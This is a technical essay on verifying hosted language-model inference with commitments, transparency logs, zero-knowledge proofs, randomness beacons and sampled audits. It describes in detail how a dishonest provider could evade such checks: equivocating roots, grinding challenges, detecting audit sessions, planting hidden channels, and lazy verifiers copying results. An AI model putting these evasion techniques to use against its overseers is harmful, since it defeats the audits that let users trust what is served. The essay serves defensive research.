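Somebody other than the provider therefore has to connect the name to the weights. Lim and Yong separate the registrar, which records the model, from the worker that runs it and the auditor that checks it. If the same company is both registrar and worker, they say, users still need an outside check of the model's identity, because a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". If the model is secret, an independent evaluator could measure its quality and hash the weights it tested. A customer who chose the model for its test results would then get the model that produced them, even if it were hollow.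 If the customer was paying for size, the evaluator would also need to inspect the weights.

Jin and colleagues consider models fine-tuned for a customer, starting from a published hash of the base model. The provider commits to records of the training as it happens, and the customer can have parts of the training recomputed in an enclave. This links the final weights to the base model, but the base model's hash still comes from the provider.

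Weights alone don't determine the text. The model outputs token numbers, and a separate table, the tokenizer's vocabulary, turns them into words. If a provider could swap the table after committing, a token that stood for "Canberra" in M's original table could become "Sydney" without any change to the weights. Lim and Yong say that a registry must also fix the tokenizer, the normalisation parameters, the rules for interpreting the model's structure, the decoding policy and the software version. Their current receipts don't cover all of this.

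### One root per request

Binding applies to one root at a time, so a provider with several roots for the same request can choose between them. It might send one root, see that the audit will expose the false record, blame a network fault and send another. It could also register ten roots in advance and later look for one whose sample misses the false record. If each root leads to a different random sample and an audit catches a false record half the time, the provider gets caught only when all ten samples would have exposed it, about once in a thousand audits.

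To prevent this, Lim and Yong require a service outside the provider's control to accept exactly one record per session before anyone knows the challenge. The service can reject duplicates and tie every retry to the original request, so a new session number doesn't give the provider another chance. Their software doesn't include such a service.

The provider could also show different roots to different people, which cryptographers call equivocation. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and M' outputs "Sydney". The provider sends the user a root for that answer. But the list of the day's sessions it shows the auditor gives the answer to the same request as "Canberra", with a root made from M's features. The auditor can open every position of every root on the list without finding anything wrong. Someone could discover the fraud only by comparing the user's root with the auditor's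 list.

An append-only public log makes that comparison possible. Liu suggests such logs as an addition to the protocol and cites Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard for logging the certificates that identify websites. A log for hosted models could work as follows:

1. The provider submits the root of every session to the log, with the user's request number.
2. The log builds a second Merkle tree whose entries are these session roots. It signs and publishes the tree's own root, called the head.
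3. The user receives a proof that their session's root is in the tree, made of neighbouring hashes as in any Merkle opening.
4. As the log grows, it proves that each new head keeps all the old entries.

The fourth step is simple in the four-entry tree. The log's head was A when it had two entries and is R = H(A, B) now that it has four. Anyone who saved A can ask for B, compute H(A, B) and check that it equals R. If the log had altered or removed either of the first two entries, this check would fail unless there was a collision in H.

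A dishonest log operator could still show different trees to different people, so users and auditors must compare the signed tree heads, or have several independent organisations sign them. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different values prove that the operator cheated. An append-only log can also contain two roots for one request, so someone has to search it for duplicates.

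### Data that disappears

A hash doesn't contain the data behind it, so the provider has to keep the data until the audit. If losing data carries no penalty, a dishonest provider can see which positions the verifier picks and then claim a disk failure whenever those positions would expose it.

If an honest provider loses the data it hashed, it can't rely on running the model again to recreate it. The second run will probably produce slightly different numbers, and a difference in the last digit gives a completely different hash. The provider must therefore store the exact bytes, unless its hardware and software give identical results every time.

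Guo and colleagues estimate that their protocol needs about one kilobyte of storage per token. A service that produces a million 400-token answers a day would have to store about 400 gigabytes for each day of the retention period. Jin and colleagues store whole hidden states at the boundaries between blocks of layers, which takes much more space. For a model with hidden states as large as Llama-3.1-70B's, storing them at ten boundaries, at 16 bits per number, would take about 65 megabytes per 400-token answer.

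Guo and colleagues let the provider delete the data after a set period if nobody has asked for an audit. This suits their auditor, who asks for a proof as soon as the answer arrives, but a user who becomes suspicious a month later may be too late. The rules therefore need to fix the retention period in advance and treat a failure to open the commitment as a failed audit. Lim and Yong acknowledge that their system has no retention contract or enforced deadline.

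### When many values are acceptable

Even with perfect records, the verifier usually has to accept a range of values rather than an exact match with its own results, because honest runs of the same model differ across hardware.

Suppose the verifier runs M and gets 2.50 for some activation. Honest providers get anything from 2.47 to 2.53, so the verifier accepts values from 2.45 to 2.55. A provider running a compressed copy of M gets 2.54 and commits to it. The hash prevents the provider from changing this value later, but 2.54 is already within the accepted range. If the copy had produced 2.70, the hash would have prevented the provider from correcting it after the challenge. But a provider that could estimate M's value well enough beforehand could commit to 2.52 instead and pass.

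Much of a dishonest run can fall in the same range as an honest one. In Guo and colleagues' tests, even the 8-billion-parameter substitute for Llama 3 70B stayed close to the reference at most tokens. The verifier therefore has to measure how often values fall outside the range over many tokens. It also has to set the range in advance, because a provider that could name its graphics card after seeing the challenge could claim whichever card allowed the largest errors.

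Tolerance can cause a bigger problem when the verifier checks one layer at a time. Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that small permitted errors can change the final output almost arbitrarily. The proof uses simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and replaces negative results with zero. For any such network, Zamir builds another that gives exactly the same outputs when it runs correctly but contains a hidden channel.

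In Zamir's numerical example, the network has 20 layers and the verifier accepts errors of up to 0.001 in each. In an honest run, the channel contains zero after the first layer. Each of the next 18 layers doubles it, so it stays at zero and the network performs the same as the original on every benchmark. A dishonest provider writes 0.001 in the channel after the first layer, which the verifier accepts. The 18 doublings turn this into about 262. The last layer multiplies it by a weight of about 0.15 and adds the result, about 40, to whichever output the provider chooses.

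To make "Sydney" beat "Canberra" in the earlier example, the provider has to add a little more than 0.58. An error of 0.000015 in the first layer would add 0.60. The verifier would then find no error in any later layer, because it checks each one against the provider's own previous values.

The provider has to put the channel into the network before registering the network, which is another reason to check any weights it registers. An independently published M wouldn't contain a channel planted by the provider, but small errors might still grow as they pass through its layers. A verifier that reruns M from the prompt avoids this problem because its reference values don't depend on the provider's. AFTUNE instead recomputes selected blocks of layers from the provider's stored values and allows for floating-point differences, so it needs a separate argument about how errors grow from block to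 block.

Exact whole-number arithmetic removes the provider's freedom to choose among values, because only one set passes when the tolerance is zero. Lim and Yong mostly use such arithmetic, but their check of the normalisation step, which rescales the hidden states, accepts a small range of values. They haven't proved that every value in this range leads to the same tokens.

### The assumptions underneath

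Liu's Merkle tree uses SHA-256, a hash function with 256-bit outputs, and its security depends on nobody being able to find a collision. The best general method for finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ hash evaluations.

Lim and Yong commit to values with HyperKZG, a polynomial commitment that uses pairings on an elliptic curve called BN254. Discrete logarithms are hard to compute in elliptic curve arithmetic, as with the powers of 2 in Schnorr's protocol but with much larger numbers. A pairing lets a verifier check a multiplication between disguised numbers without learning them. As in TensorCommitments, the scheme needs a trusted setup with a secret point that nobody may know. Lim and Yong generated the setup on their own machine, which is fine for measuring speed but unsafe in a real service. A public ceremony can combine secrets from many people, which is safe if at least one of them deletes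 their share.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their statement names no algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has set for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

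This doesn't show whether anyone can break SHA-256 or BN254. There is some indirect reassurance about SHA-256, because SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds signatures from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. A general break of SHA-256 would probably have affected those versions. But SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which a Merkle root needs.

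The reassurance doesn't cover pairings, which none of NIST's post-quantum standards use. The companies urge a faster move to those standards, which replace older public-key methods, including ones based on elliptic curves. That is a reason to be cautious about BN254, though not evidence of a weakness in it. A large enough quantum computer would break pairing-based commitments anyway, so a long-lived service should be able to replace them.

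An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), was easier to interpret because it named its targets, the HAWK signature scheme and a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than normal. Neither Liu's hashes nor Lim and Yong's polynomial commitments depend on either target.

### The property an audit needs

Let the session description consist of the user's request number and nonce, the provider's key, the registered hash of the weights and software, the decoding settings, and the full token sequences of the prompt and the answer. The commitment binds the provider if no provider with realistic computing power can do either of the following with more than negligible probability:

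- persuade two people to accept different roots for the same request; or
- open an accepted root in two ways that differ in the session description, the number of positions, or the exact value at any position.

The first condition depends on people comparing log heads as well as on cryptography.

A short root can't bind a provider with unlimited computing power. Binding such a provider would require a commitment at least as long as the data, which in Liu's protocol is about 77 kilobytes for a 400-token answer, instead of 32 bytes.

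Computational binding is enough because the provider would cheat to save money and has little time to do it. Every leaf includes a new nonce, so the provider can't start looking for two colliding versions of a leaf until the request arrives, and it has to find them before it sends the root. The 2¹²⁸ evaluations needed to find a collision by brute force would take more than ten billion years at 10²¹ hashes a second. A mathematical shortcut could make the search feasible. In a pairing-based scheme, a provider that knew the secret point could also open false values with very little computation.

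## What must stay hidden, from whom, and until when?

A commitment doesn't have to hide anything to catch a cheating provider. If the prover in the three-colouring proof sent its colours openly, it still couldn't recolour the graph afterwards to move the edge whose ends share a colour. For a hosted model, hiding protects the provider's weights and the user's conversation.

The verifier must also hide what it will check, because a provider that knows can cheat on everything else. When several machines check one another, each must hide its result until the others have committed to theirs.

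### Hashes of guessable data

A hash without a random string doesn't hide data that someone can guess, and many prompts are easy to guess. Liu's leaves contain plain hashes of the prompt and the answer, and anyone who opens a leaf sees both hashes. An outside auditor who isn't supposed to read the conversation could hash common questions until one matched. The hashes should include a random string that only the user and the provider know.

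IMMACULATE (Guo et al.) hashes the logits together with a random value r, which also serves as the sampling seed. This hides the logits as long as the provider keeps r secret. But if the user supplies the seed, to stop the provider from searching for a convenient one, the user knows r, and the provider needs to add a separate secret random string to the hash. The secret string matters most when the provider records only the top 20 tokens at each step, because lists of tokens are easier to guess than exact logits.

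If the weights are public, the hash doesn't have to hide them. Even a plain hash protects most secret weights, because nobody can guess billions of numbers. But if a "secret" model is a copy of a public one, anyone can find the match by hashing the public models in the same format.

### What openings reveal

Even when the root hides its contents, the openings can reveal them. Suppose the weights from the example of Freivalds' check, (2, 1) and (3, 5), are secret, but an auditor sees that the layer turns (4, 2) into (10, 22) for one token and (1, 3) into (5, 18) for another. If the first row of weights is (a, b), then 4a + 2b = 10 and a + 3b = 5, so a = 2 and b = 1. The second row follows in the same way. A layer with 8,192 inputs would need 8,192 tokens with independent inputs, or about 21 answers of 400 tokens. Rounding would make the result approximate.

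Logits leak the last layer in a similar way. Llama-2-7B computes 32,000 scores from a hidden state with only 4,096 entries, so most scores are fixed weighted sums of others. In a tiny model whose hidden state has two entries, Melbourne's score might always be the sum of Canberra's and Sydney's. From a few thousand complete sets of scores, an observer can work out the size of the hidden state and the last weight matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, this way through the public API for under $20. The method doesn't recover the earlier layers.

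A cryptographic proof can also leak weights unless its designers make it zero-knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every step of an answer, including the sampling. This takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. The provider commits to an encoded copy of the weights that is twice as long as the original. For example, the weights 9 and −2 could be encoded as four points on the line y = 9 − 2x. Any two of these points are enough to recover both weights.

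Each of Solberg's proofs opens 153 random groups of numbers out of about 4.2 million (2²²) in the largest blocks. After T proofs, someone who has kept all the openings holds on average a fraction

1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the groups. Half of them are enough to recover the weights, and this takes about 19,000 proofs. Guo and colleagues assume 3,000 audits a day, and at that rate the weights would leak within a week. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for open models.

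### Proofs that keep the data hidden

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this leak by mixing random numbers into the data. To hide the weight 9, the provider can pick a random k and commit to the line y = 9 + kx, using remainders after division by 23. Opening the point at x = 1 reveals only 9 + k, which could be any remainder. A second point would reveal the weight, so the provider needs more random numbers to allow more openings.

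FlashProve, Anthropic's zero-knowledge system, also limits reuse. According to Solberg, one commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches. At 24 texts per batch, that is about 16.5 million proofs, or 15 years' worth at 3,000 a day.

In the usual arrangement, which Gong and colleagues attack, only the weights and the model's internal values stay hidden from the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies this approach to a version of DeepSeek, with proofs of constant size. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) also wants to hide the provider's own instructions and the model's reasoning. That work is unfinished, since some proofs reveal the model's rough dimensions and one of the proving methods still lacks a simulator, the standard way to show that a proof reveals nothing else.

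Hidden instructions also give the provider a new way to cheat. It could have M' write an answer, paste that answer into the hidden instructions, and tell M to repeat it. A proof that M produced the answer would then be correct. Solberg prevents this by requiring the client to receive every token that M processed. A provider that wants to keep its instructions secret should have to commit to them before the user's prompt arrives, so that they can't contain an answer to it.

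Each user's prompts and answers must also stay hidden from other users. Anyone who checks one of Solberg's batched proofs needs all the prompts and answers in the batch, so Solberg says a batch should contain only one client's requests, unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to read them all.

### Which sessions are audits?

The verifier must hide which positions it wants opened until it has the root, and it must hide that it is auditing the session until it has both the answer and the root.

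If the provider sends commitments only to the few customers who ask for them, it can run M honestly for those customers and M' for everyone else, which is parallel serving again, and pass every audit. It can cheat the same way if anything else sets auditors apart, such as recognisable test prompts, their accounts, their network addresses or their habit of sending a seed. Guo and colleagues' auditor reveals itself when it asks for a proof. The provider can serve that account honestly from then on, so the auditor needs many accounts that the provider can't link.

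The verifier has to keep some secrets for longer. In Freivalds' check, it can reuse its secret numbers for many products, but each verdict gives the provider some information about them. In the small example, if the verifier rejects a false product, the provider can rule out 23 of the 529 possible pairs, because the product would have passed with any of those. With a large prime, a rejection reveals almost nothing, but the leak still grows with use. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) names this as a weakness of Slalom, an earlier system with a reusable secret.

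### When the verifier commits first

A verifier can also commit to its challenge before the prover commits to anything. An auditor could use this to show that it chose its sessions in advance and didn't later drop the ones that would embarrass a favoured provider.

Cryptographers use this order to speed up zero-knowledge proofs. The three-colouring proof needs many rounds, and it would be faster to run 100 of them at once. But the simulator would then have to guess 100 edges correctly in a single attempt, which for the wheel has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Goldreich and Kahan solved this problem in 1996 with the following order:

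1. The verifier picks all its edges and commits to them.
2. The prover commits to all its colourings.
3. The verifier opens its edges.
4. The prover opens the colours at the ends of those edges.

The simulator can run the conversation once to learn the edges, then go back to step 2 and commit to colours that fit.

A real prover can't go back, but it holds the verifier's commitment when it chooses its colours. That commitment must therefore hide the edges even from a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover's own commitment must allow only one opening, again regardless of computing power, so that the colours are fixed at step 2 and can't depend on the edges. A short hash doesn't meet the second requirement because it is only computationally binding. A protocol that uses one needs a separate argument that the prover can't build its commitment from the verifier's and then use the verifier's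 opening to complete its own.

### Tests the provider cannot see

If the provider computes on data it can't read, it can't tell which queries are tests. Secure multi-party computation is one way to do this. The user splits each number into two random shares and sends one to each of two servers. For example, 7 could be split into 20 and 10, which add up to 30 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. Neither share alone reveals the 7, but the servers can calculate with their shares by exchanging messages.

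Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use such methods to check open models:

1. A trusted party runs M on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits.
2. The user picks one sequence and inserts its tokens at random positions in the prompt. An attention setting keeps the test tokens and the prompt from affecting each other.
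3. The servers run M on the whole text without being able to read it, and return the logits for every position.
4. The user compares the logits of the test tokens with the published ones. If they match, the user draws the next token of the answer from the remaining logits.

The tests are public, like Liu's probes, but the provider can't see which one is being used, so it can't look it up. Parallel commit doesn't work either, because the user draws each token and the provider can't submit finished text from M'.

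The published logits identify a model precisely. When Pal and colleagues summed the differences across all the logits of a test sequence, honest runs differed by at most 10.91, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the total by at least 471.

However, the comparison covers only the three test tokens. The servers can still see the number of positions and could skip some. With a 128-token prompt, a provider that skips one position at random passes 128 times out of 131. If it skips half, it still passes about one time in eight.

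Pal and colleagues therefore mark the other tokens too. The user mixes one of 100 noise patterns into the prompt, and a small trained network identifies the pattern from M's final hidden states about 99% of the time. Their rule, however, requires success at every position. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would pass with 128 tokens only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). A rule that tolerated some errors would also let a dishonest provider skip a few positions.

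With this version on Llama-2-7B, two servers took 22.1 seconds to generate one token and about 38 minutes to generate 100. zkLLM took almost ten hours to generate 100 tokens. By comparison, ordinary generation took about 10 milliseconds per token for a similar model in VeriLLM's tests. The two servers must belong to different owners, because anyone who holds both shares can read everything.

Merbaum and colleagues' method needs only one server. In its private mode, the server computes only the matrix products, and the client does the rest, including attention. To hide the input (4, 2), the client can add a random mask, such as (5, 1), and send (9, 3). With the weights from Freivalds' example, the server returns (21, 42). The client then subtracts the mask's own product with the weights, (11, 20), to get the correct result, (10, 22). Computing that product for an ordinary random mask would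 take as much work as the original product, so the client builds its masks from a few random numbers and a table computed in advance. It checks the server's products with a faster version of Freivalds' method.

This mode needs a round trip for each product, so it suits machines in the same data centre. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted machine spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting mask preparation. Without privacy, the server can send all its results in one stream. A laptop on a fast connection received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second this way from a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters. For the same model, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

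*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) again uses two servers that must not collude, but neither server does more work than in ordinary inference. The client needs 179 megabytes of storage for Llama 2 70B, compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally. Merbaum and colleagues note that the client must also trust whoever prepares the verification data not to collude with a server.

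All three protocols need public weights. In the two that send out only matrix products, the client can check every product, so it doesn't need to hide which ones it will check.

### Copying another verifier's result

In VeriLLM, several nodes check each answer and earn a reward for it. Most answers are honest, so a lazy node could skip the work and approve everything, or wait for another node's verdict and copy it. Wang and colleagues use the following steps to prevent this:

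1. Each verifier reruns its part of the model and posts a signed Merkle root of its hidden states for the last token.
2. Only then does the scheduler, which coordinates the nodes, send it the original provider's hidden states.
3. The verifier compares the two and posts a hash of its verdict with a random string.
4. After all the verifiers have posted, a random draw selects some entries of the hidden states.
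5. Each verifier reveals its verdict and opens its own values at those entries. If it approved the answer but its values don't match the provider's, it loses its deposit.

The random string at step 3 is essential because there are only two possible verdicts. VeriLLM also sends live requests and checks in the same format, so a node can't tell them apart during prefill. In a test with simulated attacks, the protocol caught more than 99.9% of lazy verifiers, after 2.8 seconds on average.

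Wang and colleagues analyze a node that approves without computing anything, but not one that copies a commitment. As they describe the protocol, a lazy node could copy another verifier's root at step 1 and sign it with its own key, then wait at step 5 for the other verifier to open its values and send the same ones. The signature doesn't prevent this because the node's identity isn't part of the hashed data. Identical roots don't prove copying, since honest nodes with the same hardware may get identical results.

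The remedy is to put each node's key and a fresh random string into every leaf, and to accept only openings that contain the node's own key. A copied root then opens only to the original node's key. The same remedy applies to the verdicts at step 3.

Some commitment schemes are malleable, which means a copier can even change the committed value without knowing it. In the earlier example of Pedersen's scheme, 16 was a commitment to x = 3 with r = 5. Multiplying 16 by h = 13 gives 208, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. That 1 is a commitment to x = 4 with the same r. The copier can post it, wait for the other party to reveal 3 and 5, and then open its own commitment as 4 and 5. Pedersen's commitments hide perfectly, so hiding alone doesn't prevent this attack. A hash that includes the committer's identity prevents it, if the hash behaves like a random function.

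Nodes can still choose to share their results. VeriLLM divides the model into segments, and the scheduler gives each verifier the original output of the previous segment as its input. The verifier of segment 2 therefore receives the hidden states that the verifier of segment 1 is supposed to compute, and could pass them to that verifier before step 1. Wang and colleagues guard against collusion by letting any honest verifier submit a zero-knowledge proof of an error. This protects the user from a wrong answer, but it doesn't expose a node that approves a correct answer without doing the computation.

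| Secret | Who keeps it | When it can come out | What a leak allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Provider | Never | Others can copy the model |
| Prompt and answer | User, and the provider unless inference is private | Only to an auditor entitled to read them | Outsiders can read the conversation |
| Positions to open | Verifier | Once the root has arrived | The provider can cheat at the other positions |
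| Which sessions are audits | Verifier | Once the answer and root have arrived | Parallel serving |
| Reused numbers in Freivalds' check | Verifier | Once the verifier stops using them | False products can pass |
| A node's hidden states and verdict | That node | Once all the nodes have committed | Lazy nodes can copy them |

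## How must the challenge be drawn, and how many checks are enough?

A verifier that opens only part of a record can find the false part only by chance. A provider that can influence the draw can steer it away from that part, and even a fair draw catches little if the sample is small.

### Grinding

Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's random choice with a hash of the prover's own commitment. This is safe in Schnorr's signature because a forger needs one particular challenge out of an enormous number. In a sampled audit, most small samples miss a small false part, so most challenges let the cheater pass. The provider can commit, compute the hash and see which sample it selects. If the sample includes the false part, the provider can change the commitment and hash again, and nobody sees the failed attempts.

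Lim and Yong measured how long this takes on GPT-2, which their protocol divides into 27 chunks. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, so the challenge is drawn from the other 25. They falsified the values at one boundary, which made the chunks on both sides false, then recommitted to that boundary until the sample missed both. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the provider doesn't have to run the model again.

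| Chunks sampled | Chance that one draw hits a false chunk | Expected attempts | Average in 200 trials | Most in any trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

If a sample misses with probability q, the provider needs 1/q attempts on average to escape detection. With ten chunks sampled, it escaped after three attempts, which took less than 40 milliseconds. A much larger sample wouldn't prevent this. If the challenge picked 23 of the 25 chunks, q would be 1 in 300, and 300 attempts would take under four seconds.

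In the Llama-2-70B run, the challenge picked three of 161 chunks. A provider with one false chunk would need 1.019 attempts on average, because the first sample would nearly always miss that chunk. Each attempt would probably take longer than on GPT-2, but the provider would seldom need a second.

A hash challenge can also fail if it leaves out something the provider can still change. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a proof system for hosted reward models, which score other models' answers. To prevent this failure, the system hashes the request number, the commitment to the weights, the service configuration and all earlier proof messages before it computes any challenge. Song includes the full visible answer, so that a provider can't choose the words after seeing the sample. Neither precaution stops grinding when the sample is small, because the provider can change a random string in its commitment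 and hash everything again.

### A draw the provider can't influence

The remedy is to bring back outside randomness. The verifier sends a fresh random number only after the provider has registered one commitment, and that number determines the sample. Baser and colleagues have their verifier draw layers and positions this way. Lim and Yong tested this by fixing one commitment and trying 2,000 different challenges. With ten chunks sampled, the false boundary went undetected 33.9% of the time, close to the 35% the formula predicts for a single try.

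This satisfies an auditor that only wants to convince itself. Anyone else has to trust that the auditor didn't tell the provider the number in advance. A hostile auditor could also make an honest provider look dishonest by picking positions where ordinary rounding errors are likely to be large.

A public randomness beacon removes the need for this trust. It publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, and anyone can check the value afterwards. One such beacon, drand, produces a value every three seconds. Its operators each hold part of a secret key, and a value appears only when enough of them cooperate, so a smaller group can't predict or change it.

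Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, built a protocol called NoCherry around drand. They designed it for private data, such as secret test questions for AI models, but a provider could register its records in the same way:

1. The data holder hashes every item with a random string, signs the list and writes the number of the current beacon round, a, on it.
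2. It sends the list to several servers run by independent organisations.
3. Each server checks its clock. If round a + 2 is less than a second away or has already come out, it rejects the list.
4. When round a + 2 comes out, everyone combines its value with the hash of the list to compute which items the holder must reveal.
5. Each server signs a receipt with the registration time and the resulting sample.

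The signed round number keeps all the servers on the same round. If each server used the next round after the list arrived, a small delay could give two servers different samples. In tests of that rule with three local servers, half of the lists were assigned to two different rounds when their arrival times were spread over 1.5 seconds, and all of them were when the spread was three seconds. With the signed number, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round. But the holder has only two to five seconds to reach every server, and the tests didn't measure delays over long distances.

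A hosted service could send the answer and root immediately and let the draw follow a few seconds later, so the user wouldn't have to wait for the beacon.

### Proof of what came first

The receipts provide evidence that the commitment came before the beacon value. A valid beacon value doesn't show this, and neither does the round number on the list, because the schedule is public and a cheater can write an old number on a new list. A dishonest server could backdate a receipt, so Karamuk and colleagues have the person relying on the audit choose a set of servers in advance and demand a receipt from each. The order is then reliable if at least one of those servers reports the time honestly.

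The commitment can also become final at payment. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a protocol for checking token bills that works this way, with an auditor or user choosing what to check only after the final settlement.

Some sources of public randomness are unsuitable. In the coin flip by telephone, Alice learns the result first and can hang up if she loses. Beacons that combine secret contributions have the same weakness, because the last participant to reveal can work out the result beforehand and withhold its contribution. Karamuk and colleagues reject RANDAO, the random value built into the Ethereum blockchain, because the participants whose turns come last can bias it.

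*High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) raises a further problem with contributed randomness: nobody can tell afterwards whether a participant chose its contribution at random. It proposes computing the value from market data that anyone can record. A dishonest operator could still stop such a beacon, but everyone would notice. For an audit, a stopped beacon is a smaller problem than a biased one, as long as the rules specify in advance which later value to use.

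The provider might also blame a broken server after an unlucky draw and start again. Suppose a data holder has ten bad items among 1,000 and must reveal 100 drawn at random. It escapes detection 35% of the time with one draw, and 88% of the time if it can hide up to four failed draws and try again. NoCherry prevents this by giving each audit a name agreed in advance and having the relying party ask the servers what they registered under it. If a commitment exists and the holder doesn't complete its audit, the audit fails, even if a server really broke. In a hosted service, this trick is harder if a user already has the root, because the provider can't pretend it never sent one.

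### How many parts to open

Suppose M parts are open to random choice, b of them are false, and the verifier samples s different parts. The first pick misses the false parts with probability (M − b)/M. One true part is then gone, so the second pick misses with probability (M − b − 1)/(M − 1), and so on. The whole sample misses with probability

q = (M − b)/M × (M − b − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − b − s + 1)/(M − s + 1).

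If one chunk among 161 is false and the verifier samples three, the chance of missing the false chunk is 160/161 × 159/160 × 158/159 = 158/161. The verifier therefore samples it with probability 3/161, or 1.86%. After k independent audits of the same kind of fraud, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (158/161)ᵏ, which reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160.

Lim and Yong calculate that a sample of 20 would hit a single false chunk 12.4% of the time. If eight chunks were false, the same sample would hit at least one about 66% of the time. The provider therefore wants as few false chunks as possible. It can have only one if it invents values at a single boundary and computes everything after that boundary correctly.

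More random checks are a poor defence against such a small lie. Anchuri and colleagues suggest following several random paths through the network instead of one. To find a single altered score among Llama 2's 32,000 with 95% probability, the verifier would need about 96,000 paths. If each took 3.4 megabytes, as in their test, the provider would have to send about 330 gigabytes. It is much more efficient to check certain places every time, as Lim and Yong do with the chunk that produces the answer.

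A provider that serves a session from M' and commits to the values of M' is much easier to catch. Every position is false, so any sample will include a false one and grinding is useless. One opening may be enough if the verifier's test can reliably distinguish M' from M at a single position. Liu's protocol relies on this case.

A parallel commit falls between the two. M's features are genuine everywhere, and the record is wrong only where M' picked a token that M wouldn't have picked. If that happened at 20 of the 400 tokens in an answer, a verifier that checked the choice of token at 20 random positions would find at least one wrong token about 65% of the time. It would need to check 55 positions to reach 95%. A verifier with its own copy of M doesn't need to sample, because it can check every token in one prefill pass.

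### Sampling across sessions

A provider can also cheat in only some sessions, so the auditor has to sample those too. If the provider substitutes M' in a fraction α of requests and an audit exposes a substituted request with probability d, each random audit succeeds with probability αd. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − αd).

Guo and colleagues set α = 10% and d = 1%, which gives about 3,000 audits. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so a service with billions of requests a day needs no more audits than a small one.

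| Requests substituted | Chance of exposing a substituted request | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 300 |
| 10% | 1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 42% | 70 |

The last row uses the lowest detection rate that Guo and colleagues measured when a smaller model was substituted, with Llama 3 8B answering maths questions in place of the 70B version. A provider that altered M's logits might be harder to catch. The formula also assumes that the auditor's requests look like everyone else's and cover the same kinds of work. If the provider substitutes only on long essays and the auditor sends only factual questions, α is zero for the auditor's requests.

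### False alarms

The more audits an auditor runs, the more often it will flag an honest provider by mistake. Guo and colleagues' estimate has an upper limit of one false alarm in 100,000 audits. At that rate, an auditor running 3,000 audits a day would flag an honest provider on about 3% of days and would have a 60% chance of doing so at least once in a month. If it treated a single flag as proof of fraud, it would eventually accuse every provider it checked.

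Guo and colleagues therefore allow up to three flags a day and reject the provider at the fourth. An honest provider then has less than a one in ten million chance of being rejected on any given day. But a provider that substitutes 10% of its requests, with a 1% chance of exposure each time, averages only three flags a day. It reaches four on about 35% of days, so the auditor needs a week to have a 95% chance of catching it.

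Restarting the count each morning discards evidence from earlier days. If the auditor kept a running total, it would have a 95% chance of reaching four flags within about 7,750 audits, or a little over two and a half days. The chance of four false flags in that many audits is about one in 700,000.

These calculations hold only if the false-alarm rate is far below αd. If honest providers failed one audit in 1,000, they would also get three flags a day, and the auditor couldn't tell them from this cheater. Liu's tests can't rule out much higher rates, since the upper limit of 2.64% would allow about 79 false flags in 3,000 audits.

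False alarms may also come in groups, because a new graphics card or a software update can affect every answer. The calculation treats each audit as independent, so four flags on the day of an update are weaker evidence than it suggests.

Openings within one session are also correlated. Liu simulated a session with four openings, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. An honest session would fail 3.9% of the time if the openings were independent, but it failed 1.9% of the time with the correlation Liu had measured between positions. Honest providers therefore fail less often, but a second opening in a session gives the auditor less information than an opening in a different session.

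### Refusals and late answers

A provider that has seen the sample knows whether its proof will fail. If the fine for refusing is smaller than the fine for fraud, it will refuse every time the sample includes something false, and the larger fine will never apply. Karamuk and colleagues therefore count a selected item that the holder doesn't open as failed, as financial auditing standards do when an auditor can't examine one.

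Honest providers also have outages. If a provider missed one deadline per 1,000 audits, 3,000 audits a day would produce three misses, the same number as the cheater's flags. The rules can give the provider more time to answer the same challenge. The commitment has already fixed the record, so a delay doesn't help a cheater. A new challenge would help, because the provider could keep "failing" until it got a sample it liked. If the provider still hasn't answered when the extra time runs out, the audit should count as failed.

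The deadline has to match how long the proof takes to produce. Guo and colleagues' prototype would need about 1 to 2.5 hours to prove an answer that took ten seconds to generate. There also has to be a record that the provider received the challenge. If a public beacon determines both the sessions and the positions, the provider can work out the challenge itself, so it can't claim that the message got lost.

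### Requests that share one sample

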